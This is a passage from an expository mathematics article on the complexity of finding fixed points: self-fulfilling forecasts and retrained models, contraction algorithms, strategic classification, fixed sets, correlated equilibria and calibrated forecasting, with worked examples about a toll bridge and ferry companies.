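Diakonikolas also found a class of maps for which the search is easy even though ρ can be as high as 1.4. These maps may stretch the distance between two models, but only by an amount limited by the larger of the models' two gaps, so strong reactions are possible only if at least one of the models is far from consistent. For these maps, a more elaborate Halpern method, which lowers the weight step by step, finds a model with a gap of ε in a number of rounds proportional to D/ε.

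### Halving with many parameters

Halpern iteration takes about ten times as many rounds for each extra digit of accuracy. If ρ is at most 1 and distances are Euclidean, a different method needs only a fixed number of extra tests per digit. This method generalises the halving method used for the bridge.

Suppose that retraining a model x gives G(x), and let x* be a stable model, meaning that G(x*) = x*. Since G does not increase distances, G(x) is at least as close to x* as x is. So x* lies either on the plane halfway between x and G(x) or on G(x)'s side of it. We can therefore draw a parallel plane through x and rule out everything on the side away from G(x). Each test shows which half of the space contains a stable model, however many parameters there are, just as a test with one number showed whether the consistent forecast was higher or lower.

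The ellipsoid method turns this into an algorithm. It encloses the remaining candidates in an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, and tests the model at its centre. It then encloses the remaining half in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats. The running time is polynomial in the number of parameters and the number of digits of accuracy, and does not depend on how close ρ is to 1.

If ρ is slightly above 1, the cuts are no longer exactly right. Anagnostides and colleagues show that a version of the method still works when ρ is at most 1 + ε, but it finds only a model whose accuracy is proportional to the fourth root of ε. Guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.01 would require ρ − 1 to be on the order of 10⁻⁸, compared with 0.01/D for Halpern iteration. The fourth root comes from taking a square root twice, first because the method finds an average of many models that satisfies a weaker condition than stability,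 and again when turning stability into a small gap. It is not known whether a fast method could tolerate values of ρ as far above 1 as Halpern iteration can.

| Strength of feedback | What a method can find | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ρ below 1 | A model with any gap ε, by retraining | Rounds proportional to log(1/ε)/(1 − ρ) when ρ is close to 1 |
| ρ at most 1, straight-line distance | A model with any gap ε, by the ellipsoid method | Polynomial in the number of parameters and log(1/ε) |
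| ρ clearly below 1 + ε/D | A model with gap ε, by fixed-weight Halpern iteration | Rounds roughly proportional to 1/ε |
| ρ at most 1 + ε, straight-line distance | A model with accuracy of order ε^(1/4), by the ellipsoid method | Polynomial in the number of parameters and log(1/ε) |
| ρ at most 1 + ε/0.0147 | An ε-stable model | PPAD-hard |

### What retraining can reveal

A bank usually can't observe its customers' response map directly. It has to use a model, collect the new data and retrain, and each round counts as one query. Anagnostides and colleagues apply the 1989 bound on trial forecasts to this setting. For the damped map, the answer to a query is (1 − λ)x + λT(x). Anyone who knows x and λ can work out T(x) from this, so a retraining round gives exactly as much information as evaluating T at x. Finding a model with a gap of ε therefore takes a number of retraining rounds exponential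 in the number of parameters, even when ρ exceeds 1 only by an amount proportional to ε. This holds for every method that learns about the data only by retraining.

The main theorem of Anagnostides and colleagues assumes that each parameter has its own upper and lower limit, so the permitted models form a cube. Machine learning engineers often limit the overall size of the parameters instead, which gives a ball. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the search stays PPAD-hard for any convex set that contains a ball and fits inside a larger one.

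The proof places an equilateral triangle inside the set, with a hard Sperner colouring on a fine grid, and assigns each colour an arrow that points inwards at right angles to one side. The three arrows add up to zero, so they can cancel only where all three colours meet. Outside the triangle, the proof chooses colours whose arrows point back towards it, so there are no solutions there. This works with only two parameters but requires an exponentially small tolerance. For the cube, the problem is hard even at a constant tolerance.

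### Contractions under other distances

So far we have measured the straight-line distance between models. We could instead use the largest difference in any one parameter, as earlier sections did for forecasts. If we measure the three quantities in ρ to match, retraining still converges whenever ρ is below 1. But the ellipsoid method's cuts depend on straight-line distance, so we can no longer fall back on it when 1 − ρ is tiny.

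Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding a stable model can be as hard as solving a simple stochastic game, even though the retraining map G always brings any two models closer together. In such a game, which Anne Condon studied in 1992, a token moves along the arrows of a network. One player chooses the next arrow at some nodes, the opponent chooses it at others, and at the rest it is chosen at random. The first player wins if the token reaches a target.

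A consistent forecast for this game gives each node a winning probability. This is the highest probability among the next nodes if the first player moves, the lowest if the opponent moves, and the average at a chance node. Changing the probabilities by at most some amount changes the highest, lowest and average by at most that amount. Adding a small chance that the game stops at each move turns this rule into a contraction. That chance has to be exponentially small so that it doesn't affect who is favoured, so simply re-forecasting until the probabilities settle may take exponentially many rounds.

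*Computing a Fixed Point of Contraction Maps in Polynomial Queries* (2024), by Xi Chen, Yuhao Li and Mihalis Yannakakis, gives a method that needs a number of queries proportional to d² log(1/ε) for d parameters, however close ρ is to 1. They later reduced this to d log(1/ε). The obstacle is choosing each query, which has to be at a balanced point of the region that could still contain the answer. The three used Brouwer's theorem to prove that such a point exists, so finding it is itself a search for a fixed point. Their first method did this by brute force, which can take exponential time.

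Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*, observed that balanced points are the fixed points of a map that never increases distances, so known algorithms can find them faster than brute force. They also showed how to split the parameters into two blocks and search over the first, answering each query with a search over the second. *Faster Approximate Fixed Points of ℓ∞-Contractions* (2026) used this idea to find fixed points in subexponential time, with an exponent that grows roughly with the square root of d.

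*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) reduced the exponent to a multiple of log² d. The algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point, and in each round it cuts an eighth off the cube's width in every direction, from either the lower or the upper side. About 104 rounds reduce the width by a factor of a million. The hard part is deciding which side to cut. The algorithm first solves problems with half as many parameters, which gives a correct answer only when the fixed point is extremely close to a side. It then combines many of these weak answers by majority vote, a technique called boosting, to get a reliable enough one.

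These results weaken the evidence of hardness in this setting. When Anagnostides and colleagues published their result in January 2026, no known deterministic algorithm for simple stochastic games ran faster than exponential time, although some randomised ones did. By October, a preprint had presented a quasi-polynomial algorithm. OpenAI released similar algorithms for related games at about the same time, but those rely on the games' reinforcing structure, whereas Soleymani and Farina's works for any contraction of this kind. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is still open. No comparable speed-up is known for the PPAD-hard cases with ρ above 1.

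### People who adapt to a classifier

In many applications, the data shift because people deliberately change the model's inputs. For example, if a bank publishes its rule for accepting loan applications, an applicant may open an extra account or move debt to another card to pass. Computer scientists call this strategic classification and describe it as a game. A Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each type of applicant, and a Contestant, who represents the applicants, decides which type each should imitate. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's payoff, and imitation reduces it. The Jury wants to accept exactly the qualified applicants after they have adapted.

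In 2016 Hardt and colleagues proved that finding the best rule is NP-complete. Such a rule is an optimal model, because the Jury takes the applicants' reaction into account when choosing it. When the best solution is too hard to find, engineers often settle for a local optimum, here a rule that the Jury cannot improve by changing its decision about a single type. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding even a local optimum is PLS-hard.

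PLS, short for "polynomial local search", is another subclass of TFNP. In a PLS problem, each candidate solution has a score and a list of neighbours, and the task is to find a candidate with no better neighbour. One always exists, because a search that moves to a better neighbour at each step never revisits a candidate, and there are finitely many candidates, so it must eventually stop. As with END-OF-LINE, the search may take exponentially many steps. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in the class.

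One of these is local max-cut, the task of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that moving any one node would not increase the total weight of the links between the groups. Anagnostides and colleagues turn this into a loan problem. Each node becomes an unqualified applicant, and each link of weight w becomes a qualified applicant who counts for 2w in the Jury's score. The qualified applicant can easily imitate the applicants for the two nodes the link connects.

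The Jury cannot accept the qualified applicants directly, because each one has an unqualified double who counts for 2w + 1 and would imitate them. Instead, the Jury has to accept some node applicants for the qualified applicants to imitate. Accepting a node applicant is a mistake that lowers the Jury's payoff by the total weight of the node's links, but it also raises the payoff by 2w for each link whose other end the Jury has rejected.

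Suppose a node has a link of weight 3 to an accepted node and a link of weight 5 to a rejected node. Accepting it subtracts 8 from the Jury's score and adds 10, so the score rises by 2. Moving it to the accepted group adds the link of weight 5 to the cut and removes the link of weight 3, so the cut's weight also rises by 2. The two changes are always equal, so a rule that the Jury cannot improve by changing one decision is a solution to local max-cut.

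This result concerns optimal rules and does not show that stable ones are hard to find. A rule is stable if it is the Jury's best choice given how applicants currently present themselves, and they are already responding to it as well as they can, so it corresponds to a Nash equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a stable rule is PPAD-hard if the Jury must choose from a given list of rules and its choice also determines how much imitation costs, for instance through audits and penalties. The proof relies heavily on those variable costs. If the costs are fixed, as in the standard version, the complexity is open, and they suspect the problem may be easier.

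## Replacing one forecast with a lottery or a set

A forecaster who cannot find one consistent forecast could instead draw a forecast at random from several. The conditions then apply to the lottery as a whole, so no single forecast in it has to come true. Some of these conditions are much easier to meet.

### Right on average

An expected fixed point is a lottery over forecasts in which the mean forecast equals the mean outcome. Re-forecasting finds an approximate one for any response map, even if the forecasts never converge. The forecaster starts from any forecast, stops after T forecasts and gives each a probability of 1/T.

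If the forecasts are x₁, x₂, …, x_T, their outcomes are x₂, x₃, …, x_(T+1). The two lists share every entry except x₁ and x_(T+1), so their means differ by (x_(T+1) − x₁)/T. If no two permitted forecasts are further apart than D, the means differ by at most D/T. With a hundred forecasts of shares between 0 and 1, the means therefore differ by at most one percentage point for each figure, however many figures there are and however sharply people react.

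For the bridge, re-forecasting from 0 gives 0.982, 0.003, 0.981, 0.003 and so on. The first ten forecasts have a mean of 0.4920, and their outcomes have a mean of 0.4923. A lottery with equal chances of 0.981 and 0.003 matches the two means even more closely, at 0.492 each. But each forecast is still wrong by about 98 percentage points, because only 0.3% of drivers come if the city announces 98.1%, and 98.1% come if it announces 0.3%.

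The means agree because the two errors have opposite signs and cancel. A small average gap, as defined earlier, is a much stronger condition because it averages the sizes of the errors. If the city published the two forecasts on alternate days, its toll budget for the month would be about right, but drivers would get useless advice every morning. Publishing the mean would not help, because only about 28.5% of drivers take the bridge when the forecast is 49.2%.

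*Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) uses expected fixed points to design algorithms that learn to play games. It also shows that earlier learning algorithms, which play each strategy in a sequence with equal probability, implicitly use an expected fixed point.

### Why the condition is so weak

Re-forecasting needs ten times as many forecasts for each extra digit of accuracy, but a faster method needs only two queries for the bridge. A forecast of 0 is too low by 0.982, and a forecast of 1 is too high by 0.998. If the city announces 0 with probability 50.4% and 1 with probability 49.6%, the errors cancel on average.

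When a forecast has many figures, each error can be drawn as an arrow from the forecast to its outcome, and the task is to find forecasts whose arrows average to zero. If all the arrows found so far lean in one direction, the forecaster tests the permitted forecast furthest in that direction. Its outcome cannot lie any further, so its arrow does not lean that way. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, describe how the ellipsoid method turns this into an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of figures and the number of digits of accuracy.

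If each figure can be anything from 0% to 100%, the furthest forecast in any direction is a corner, where every figure is 0% or 100%. The method can therefore produce a lottery made up entirely of absurd forecasts. Even if drivers ignored the city's forecast and exactly half of them always took the bridge, a lottery with equal chances of 0% and 100% would meet the condition, because its mean is 50%.

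### Fixed sets

A stricter alternative is a fixed set, which is a finite set of forecasts in which every forecast is a weighted average of the outcomes that forecasts in the set lead to. If half the drivers take the bridge whatever the forecast, every outcome is 50%, so the only fixed set contains just the 50% forecast.

A fixed point is a fixed set with one member. A cycle is a fixed set in which each forecast is the outcome of another, such as 0.981 and 0.003 for the bridge. Some fixed sets are neither, such as forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 for the bridge, which lead to outcomes of 0.953 and 0.007. Both forecasts lie between these outcomes, so each is a weighted average of them, although the first forecast is off by 85 percentage points and the second by 89.

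If the response map is a contraction with constant L < 1, the only fixed set contains just the consistent forecast. Let r be the largest distance from the consistent forecast to any member of a fixed set. Every outcome is at most Lr from the consistent forecast, so any average of outcomes is too. Each member of the set is such an average, so r ≤ Lr, and r must be zero because L is below 1.

The run of T forecasts above is also an approximate fixed set. Each forecast after the first is exactly the outcome of the one before, so only the first has to be matched with the outcome of the last, which may be far away. The average error is at most D/T, so about 1/ε forecasts are enough for an accuracy of ε.

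### Few forecasts and high accuracy

Fixed sets become hard to find when they must be both small and very accurate. In October 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that for every constant C there is a constant c such that, given a response map for d figures, it is PPAD-hard to find a fixed set of at most d^C forecasts with an accuracy of d^(−c).

Re-forecasting is consistent with this result because at that accuracy it may need about d^c forecasts, more than the limit allows. For example, if C were 1 and c were 2, a forecaster with 100 figures would have to reach an accuracy of 0.0001 within 100 forecasts, while re-forecasting could take 10,000.

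The proof needs a far larger c than this. If K is the largest number of forecasts allowed, the proof as written requires an accuracy finer than 1/K^8192. A more careful argument might lower the exponent, but the theorem doesn't cover a forecaster who accepts a hundred forecasts and an accuracy of one percentage point.

A lottery can be a program that draws forecasts from a set too large to write out, but the problem stays hard for such programs if the required accuracy tightens as the set grows.

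### Why short cycles give away a consistent forecast

The proof relies on damping, as the hardness result for stable models did. Each forecast moves only a small fraction α of the way towards its outcome under f, which rules out short cycles of forecasts with large gaps.

Suppose that k forecasts form a cycle under the damped map. If distances are at most 1, each step has length at most α, so all k forecasts lie within kα of one another, and their errors under f differ by at most (L + 1)kα. The steps around a cycle add up to zero, so the errors average to zero. Every forecast in the cycle therefore has a gap of at most (L + 1)kα under f.

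With L = 2.5 and cycles of at most ten forecasts, an α of 1/3,500 guarantees that every gap is at most one percentage point. Anyone who found such a cycle would have found an approximately consistent forecast for f, so finding short cycles is as hard as finding consistent forecasts.

### Several dampings at once

A single damping is not enough for fixed sets in general, because their members can stay far apart. Suppose that when the forecast share of people joining a messaging service is x, the actual share is 2x − 0.5, with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. Then nobody joins if the forecast is 25%, and everybody joins if it is 75%. The consistent forecasts are 0%, 50% and 100%.

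If α is 0.01, the damped outcomes are 24.75% and 75.25%. A weighted average of these gives 25%, with about 99.5% of the weight on the first and 0.5% on the second, and swapping the weights gives 75%. The two forecasts therefore form a fixed set, although each is 25 points away from its undamped outcome. The same is true however small α is, as long as the smaller weight shrinks with it.

But these weights work for only one value of α. With α = 0.0001 and the same weights, both forecasts must equal the same consistent forecast. With α = 0.5, each must have a gap of at most about one point. Anagnostides and colleagues exploit this by combining several copies of the response map, each with its own α, into one larger map. A forecast for the larger map contains one forecast for each copy, and a single set of weights must work for every copy.

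A larger set can appear consistent at more values of α, but the number of values needed to detect inconsistency grows only with the logarithm of the size of the set. The proof considers a random walk that moves between forecasts according to the weights. A longer walk may spread over more forecasts, but its entropy, which measures this spread, can never exceed the logarithm of the number of forecasts. With enough copies, the entropy must barely grow in at least one. In that copy, the forecasts that the walk typically reaches lie close together, and their errors nearly average to zero. As with cycles, at least one of these forecasts must have a small gap.

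OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supplied the argument that uses several values of α. Anagnostides and colleagues, who had already proved a weaker result in low dimensions, then simplified and rewrote the proof.

### Who sees the draw

The work on fixed sets does not cover a public that reacts to a lottery over forecasts, so what follows is an interpretation. Suppose first that the city draws a forecast and publishes it. Drivers respond to the forecast they read, so each published forecast has its own error, and the forecasts are correct only on average over many draws.

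If the city publishes the lottery without the draw, f no longer describes the response. Drivers who read that the share will be 98.1% or 0.3% with equal probability might plan for the average, in which case about 28.5% would come. They might also respond in some other way, so the city would need a response map that takes lotteries as inputs. A lottery that came true under that map would be a fixed point of it, so the city would again have to search for a fixed point, now in a larger space.

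The city could also send each driver a private forecast. If a random half of the drivers read 98.1% and the rest read 0.3%, about 49.2% would cross the bridge, which matches the mean forecast. But every driver would have read a false number and would probably stop believing the forecasts.

### Private recommendations

Private messages work better if they recommend an action that the recipient wants to take. Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 as correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a combination of strategies from a known lottery and tells each player only their own part. The lottery is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying.

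Suppose two ferry companies are each deciding whether to add a boat. If neither does, each earns 6. If only one does, it earns 7 and the other earns 2. If both do, each earns nothing. A mediator chooses between "neither", "only the first" and "only the second" with equal probability.

If the mediator tells a company not to add a boat, the company knows that its rival is equally likely to add one or not, so it earns 4 on average by obeying and 3.5 by disobeying. If the mediator tells it to add a boat, it knows that its rival will not add one, so it earns 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. Both companies therefore obey, and the lottery is a correct forecast of what they will do. It would not be correct if they received different information.

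| What each company sees | What happens |
|---|---|
| The lottery and its own recommendation | Both obey, and the lottery comes true |
| The whole draw | "Neither" fails, because each company can earn 7 instead of 6 by adding a boat |
| Only the lottery | Each company earns the same on average either way; if each adds a boat with probability 1/3, both do so in 1/9 of cases, although the lottery rules this out |

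### Why correlated equilibria seemed easy

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' strategies are independent. Correlated equilibria are easier to find because each condition is linear in the probabilities of the lottery. The ferry companies' lottery has four probabilities and four conditions, one for each recommendation to each company. Linear programming efficiently finds a correlated equilibrium of any game given as a payoff table. In 2008 Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden extended this to many games with large numbers of players but short descriptions.

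Both methods need each player to have a manageable number of strategies. Many games have far more, such as those where a strategy is a route through a network or a list of prices. In May 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues gave the first evidence that correlated equilibria can be hard to find in such games. They showed that the problem is at least as hard as finding the fixed point of a contraction, with no restriction on how distance is measured. The quasi-polynomial algorithm for one kind of contraction later weakened that evidence. The theorem about fixed sets made it possible to show that the problem is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD.

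The imitation game links the lottery to the fixed set. In this game, the forecaster tries to match the world's outcome y, and the world tries to match f(x). In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator recommends x to the forecaster and y to the world. The forecaster obeys only if x is the average of the outcomes that might have accompanied x, and the world obeys only if y is the average of f over the forecasts that might have accompanied y. Each x is therefore an average of values of f at forecasts in the lottery, so those forecasts form a fixed set. If a player can gain at most ε by disobeying, the set is fixed to accuracy 2√ε.

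Not every fixed set comes from a correlated equilibrium. In the bridge game, if the mediator told the forecaster to announce 98.1%, it would have to tell the world to choose 98.1% too, but the world would prefer 0.3%. The game's only correlated equilibrium is the consistent forecast of 42.9%.

The hardness result has the same limits on accuracy and on the number of combinations as the one for fixed sets. It holds for two players whose payoffs are quadratic in their own strategies. A lottery over several Nash equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so finding such a lottery is just as hard. Anagnostides and colleagues prove, without any unproven assumption, that algorithms that can only query the payoffs need a number of queries that grows almost exponentially with d.

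### Where they remain easy

The outcome depends on the kind of game and on how much error the players tolerate.

| Game | Difficulty of finding a correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Payoff table | Polynomial time |
| Markov games (players move through a series of states) with a fixed number of players and a limited number of steps | Polynomial time |
| Very many strategies, fixed error | Polynomial time, but with an exponent that grows quickly as the error shrinks |
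| Continuous strategies and quadratic payoffs, small error and few combinations | PPAD-hard |
| Strategies limited by linear constraints, payoffs that multiply the players' choices | PPAD-hard at exponentially small error, and at polynomially small error if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true |
| Games like poker, with successive moves and hidden information | Open |

The search also becomes easier if players can disobey a recommendation only by applying a rule from a limited family, such as the linear functions. An algorithm then has to find, for any given rule, a lottery over recommendations such that the player gains nothing by applying the rule. If payoffs are linear, the player's gain depends only on how the rule shifts the mean strategy, so an expected fixed point of the rule is enough. If payoffs are concave, meaning that further changes in a strategy bring diminishing returns, the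 mean is not enough and the lottery has to satisfy the same condition as a fixed set. Anagnostides and colleagues show that re-forecasting still works in that case, in time polynomial in 1/ε, if the number of players is fixed.

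## Forecasts that are right on average over many rounds

A lottery balances the errors of several possible forecasts for one occasion, but a forecaster who publishes every day can balance errors over time. Suppose the city announces each morning the probability that the bridge will jam. One day's traffic cannot show that a 70% forecast was wrong, but if the city announces 70% on 100 days and the bridge jams on only 30 of them, the forecasts are clearly poor. A forecaster is calibrated if, for each probability p it announces, the event happens on a fraction p of the occasions when it announces p.

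The calibration error measures how far a forecaster is from being calibrated. For each forecast the city has announced, we take the difference between that forecast and the frequency of jams on the days it was announced, then average these differences over all days. If the city also announced 20% on 300 days and the bridge jammed on 60 of them, the difference is 40 points on a quarter of the days and zero on the rest, so the calibration error is 10 points.

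Readers can treat calibrated forecasts as probabilities without knowing how the forecaster works. *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a planner who earns $100 from a picnic if the day is dry and loses $900 if it rains. The planner should go ahead only if the chance of rain is below 10%. If the forecasts are calibrated, following this rule earns at least about as much over time as always holding or always cancelling the picnic.

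### Why a fixed rule fails

Suppose drivers crowd onto a bridge when the announced chance of a jam is below 50%, and avoid it otherwise. The bridge then jams exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast misses by at least 50 points. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, give the same example with an agent who makes it rain exactly when the forecast chance of rain is below 50%.

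No deterministic rule can guarantee calibration, because anyone who knows the rule can work out the forecast, even if it is kept secret. But in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a randomised rule can. Their forecaster draws each forecast at random, and the agent has to act before seeing the draw. Even an agent who knows the rule, the past record and the probabilities for today's draw cannot keep the calibration error large.

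### Making today's error offset past errors

*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a particularly simple randomised rule for yes/no events. Suppose the city uses only the forecasts 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. For each one, it records the past error, which is the frequency of jams on days with that forecast minus the forecast. An unused forecast has an error of zero.

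If any forecast has an error of zero, the city announces it. Otherwise the error is positive at 0% and negative at 100%, so some forecast has a positive error while the next one up has a negative error. The city picks one of these two at random, with probabilities that make their average past error zero.

Suppose that after 30 days the city has announced 40% on ten days, five of which had jams, and 60% on ten days, four of which had jams. It announced the other forecasts on the remaining ten days, and 60% is the lowest forecast with a negative error. The next days might go as follows.

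| Day | Past error at 40% | Past error at 60% | Chance of announcing 40% | Forecast drawn | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | +10 points | −20 points | 67% | 40% | Jam |
| 32 | +14.5 points | −20 points | 58% | 60% | Jam |
| 33 | +14.5 points | −14.5 points | 50% | 60% | Jam |
| 34 | +14.5 points | −10 points | 41% | | |

Three jams in a row raise the chance of announcing 60% from 33% to 59%. This increase is meant only to make each new error offset the old ones, and it does not rely on the assumption that jams will continue.

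We can see why this works by multiplying the drawn forecast's past error by today's error, with a jam counted as 1 and a clear day as 0. The product is negative when today's error offsets the past one. On day 31, if the bridge jams, the product is 0.1 × 0.6 with probability 2/3 and −0.2 × 0.4 with probability 1/3, which averages to about 0.013. If the bridge stays clear, the average is also about 0.013. The two averages are equal because the outcome is multiplied by the average past error, which is zero. The 0.013 comes from the gap between the 40% and 60% forecasts, and a finer grid reduces it.

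Foster and Hart prove that the long-run calibration error is at most half the distance between neighbouring forecasts, which is ten points here. No rule with the same forecasts can guarantee a smaller error, because if jams happened at random on 10% of days, forecasts of 0% and 20% would both be off by ten points. Foster and Hart call the method forecast hedging and note that it involves "backcasting" rather than predicting the next outcome.

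### When the public sees the forecast

The guarantee disappears if drivers see the drawn forecast before choosing a route. With the drivers described above, the bridge always jams after a forecast of 40% and never after one of 60%. The two past errors approach +60 and −60 points. The city announces each forecast about half the time, and its calibration error approaches 60 points.

Foster and Hart call a forecasting procedure leaky if it stays calibrated even when others see each forecast before they act. Self-fulfilling forecasts need this property, because people must read a forecast before they can respond to it.

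A forecaster can stay calibrated even if its forecasts are leaked before the outcomes are decided, provided the calibration error combines nearby forecasts. In an example from Foster and Hart's 2018 work, a forecaster announces 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99% on 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. The ordinary calibration error is about 33 points, even though it rained on exactly 30% of the 300 days and every forecast was within 0.01 points of 30%. Smooth calibration pools days with similar forecasts, giving more weight to closer ones, so this forecaster is smoothly calibrated.

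The city can then handle its contrary drivers by announcing 49.99% and 50.01% on alternate days. The bridge jams every other day, so every forecast is close to the actual rate of 50%. Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic procedure can guarantee smooth calibration whatever the public does. Because the procedure uses no randomness, the guarantee holds even if the public sees each forecast before acting.

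This weaker kind of calibration can still mislead some readers. A driver who takes the bridge only when the forecast is below 50% will sit in a jam every other day and avoid an empty bridge on the days in between. Foster and Hart reply that a reader near a threshold is almost indifferent between the two actions, and that a reader who switches gradually between them needs only an approximate forecast. Their defence therefore doesn't cover readers who switch abruptly.

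### Two ways to compute a calibrated forecast

To hedge with a deterministic forecast, the city pools the errors of past forecasts near each possible forecast, so the pooled error varies continuously with the forecast. It then looks for a forecast whose pooled error is zero, or one at the edge of the permitted range where any new error can only offset the old ones. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that one exists. For a single yes/no event, the city can find it by repeatedly halving the range, but for a forecast with many numbers it faces a general fixed-point problem every day.

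A randomised procedure solves an easier problem. The city chooses probabilities for its possible forecasts so that the expected product of past and new errors is small whatever the outcome. This is a two-player zero-sum game, which linear programming can solve. Foster and Hart describe how the approaches differ.

| | Randomised procedure | Deterministic procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Problem to solve each round | Minimax problem | Fixed-point problem |
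| Kind of calibration | Ordinary | Smooth, or a similar version that they call continuous |
| If the public sees the forecast before acting | Calibration can fail | Calibration holds |
| If players best-reply to the forecasts | Play averages out to a correlated equilibrium | Play is close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds |

The linear program has a variable for every point on the grid of possible forecasts, so it becomes very large when the forecast contains many numbers. Some procedures don't fit neatly into either column. For example, the rule in the numerical run chooses at random only between neighbouring forecasts, and with a fine enough grid such a rule can be smoothly calibrated even when the public sees which forecast was chosen.

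Leaky procedures need fixed points because their errors cannot always cancel. Suppose the outcome is a share f(x), as with the original bridge forecast, and f is continuous. On days when the forecast is close to some value c, the outcome is close to f(c), and so is the average outcome on those days. Smooth calibration requires that average to be close to c, so most of the forecasts must be nearly self-consistent. Running a smoothly calibrated forecaster against f is therefore a way to find approximate fixed points of f.

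### From a calibrated forecaster to a Nash equilibrium

Hazan and Kakade (2012) prove a hardness result in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* by showing how to use a calibrated forecaster to find an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game.

Weak calibration is closely related to smooth calibration. It divides the set of possible forecasts into cells whose width is at most a chosen precision ε, like the small triangles in Sperner's lemma. It then splits the error of each forecast among the corners of its cell, giving more to closer corners. The weak calibration error is the sum of the sizes of the accumulated errors at all the corners, divided by the number of rounds.

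The players must respond continuously to the forecasts, but best replies can jump, as in matching pennies. Hazan and Kakade replace them with smoothed best replies. The player shifts each probability in the forecast by a random amount of up to δ, finds the best reply to the shifted forecast, and averages these replies over all such shifts. In matching pennies with δ = 0.1, Column always plays Heads when the forecast probability that Row plays Heads is at most 0.4, always plays Tails when it is at least 0.6, and changes gradually in between. If each player has d strategies and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a smoothed best reply has an expected payoff at most 2dδ below that of an exact best reply.

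The reduction then has four steps:

1. The forecaster announces a probability for each pair of strategies that the two players might choose.
2. Each player computes a smoothed best reply to the forecast of the other player's strategy, and draws a strategy from it.
3. The forecaster observes the two strategies, updates its record and makes the next forecast. Steps 1 to 3 repeat for T rounds.
4. The algorithm picks one of the T rounds at random, and then picks a corner of the cell that contains that round's forecast, favouring closer corners. It outputs the players' smoothed best replies to that corner.

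The output is an approximate equilibrium because the errors that different rounds contribute to the same corner p cannot cancel. The forecasts in those rounds are all within ε of p, so the players' smoothed replies are nearly the same as their replies to p. The errors therefore all point in nearly the same direction, from p towards the replies to p. If the calibration error is small, p must be close to the replies to p at most of the corners that the algorithm might pick, weighted by how often it picks them. At such a corner, each player's reply is nearly a best reply to what the other player actually does, so the two replies form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

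Choosing δ involves a trade-off. A large δ makes the replies change slowly, so forecasts in the same cell lead to similar replies, but it also makes the replies worse. Hazan and Kakade set δ to the cube root of ε. If F is a bound on the weak calibration error, the output is then, with probability above one half, an equilibrium in which neither player can gain more than

4F + 22dε^(1/3)

by deviating. This requires d to be above 2 and ε to be below 1/d³. With ten strategies each, the second term falls to about 0.1 only when ε is about 10⁻¹⁰.

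### The exact conditions

Hazan and Kakade combine their reduction with Chen, Deng and Teng's hardness result for two-player games with inverse-polynomial error. They suppose that some weakly calibrated forecaster meets all of these conditions:

- It works for every precision ε above 0, whatever the outcomes are.
- Its calibration error is at most ε^c, for some constant c above 0.
- Its total computing time over all rounds is polynomial in 1/ε and in the number of possible outcomes.

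Then PPAD ⊆ RP, which means randomised algorithms could solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. Most researchers believe this is false.

The condition on computing time applies to the total over all rounds, so the result also rules out a forecaster that computes each forecast quickly but needs exponentially many rounds. It does not rule out a forecaster whose running time is polynomial in the number of outcomes but grows exponentially as ε shrinks. It also doesn't apply to ordinary calibration by a randomised forecaster whose draw the players do not see. Hazan and Kakade left open whether such a forecaster can achieve ordinary calibration efficiently.

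### Many outcomes and a fixed error

For years, every known method for making calibrated forecasts of an event with d possible outcomes needed a number of rounds exponential in d, roughly (1/ε)^d for a calibration error of ε. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) reduced this to about d^(1/ε²), which is polynomial in d for any fixed ε.

Peng's forecaster is a random choice among about log(d)/ε² simpler forecasters. Each one announces how often each outcome has occurred in a recent period, and the length of that period differs between them. One of these forecasts can be far off if the outcomes keep changing, such as when the first outcome dominates for a while and then the second does. In that case, the outcomes within a shorter period are less varied than those over the longer one, so their entropy, a measure of unpredictability, is lower. Entropy is always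 between 0 and log d, so it can't drop by much at every length. The average error over all the simpler forecasters must therefore be small.

Fishelson and Mohri reduced the number of rounds further in October 2026, to d^O(1/ε), where O(1/ε) means at most a constant times 1/ε. Their method also works for d yes/no events at once, such as rain in each of d cities, with the error measured in the city where the forecast is worst. Earlier methods for that problem needed a number of rounds exponential in d. The work is a preprint, and several AI models helped develop its proofs.

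After each round, the algorithm stores a weighted average of past outcomes. The latest outcome gets a weight of 1, the one before it 1/3, the one before that 1/5, and so on, scaled to add up to 1. After three rounds, the latest outcome counts for 65%, the second for 22% and the first for 13%. The algorithm makes each new forecast by picking one of the stored averages at random, with probabilities given by the same weights, so it is more likely to pick a recent one.

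The following table shows roughly how many rounds these bounds allow for an event with 1,000 possible outcomes, if we treat the unstated constants in the exponents as 1 and ignore logarithmic factors.

| Calibration error (ε) | Older methods | Peng | Fishelson and Mohri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10³⁰¹ | 10¹² | 10⁶ |
| 0.2 | 10⁶⁹⁹ | 10⁷⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
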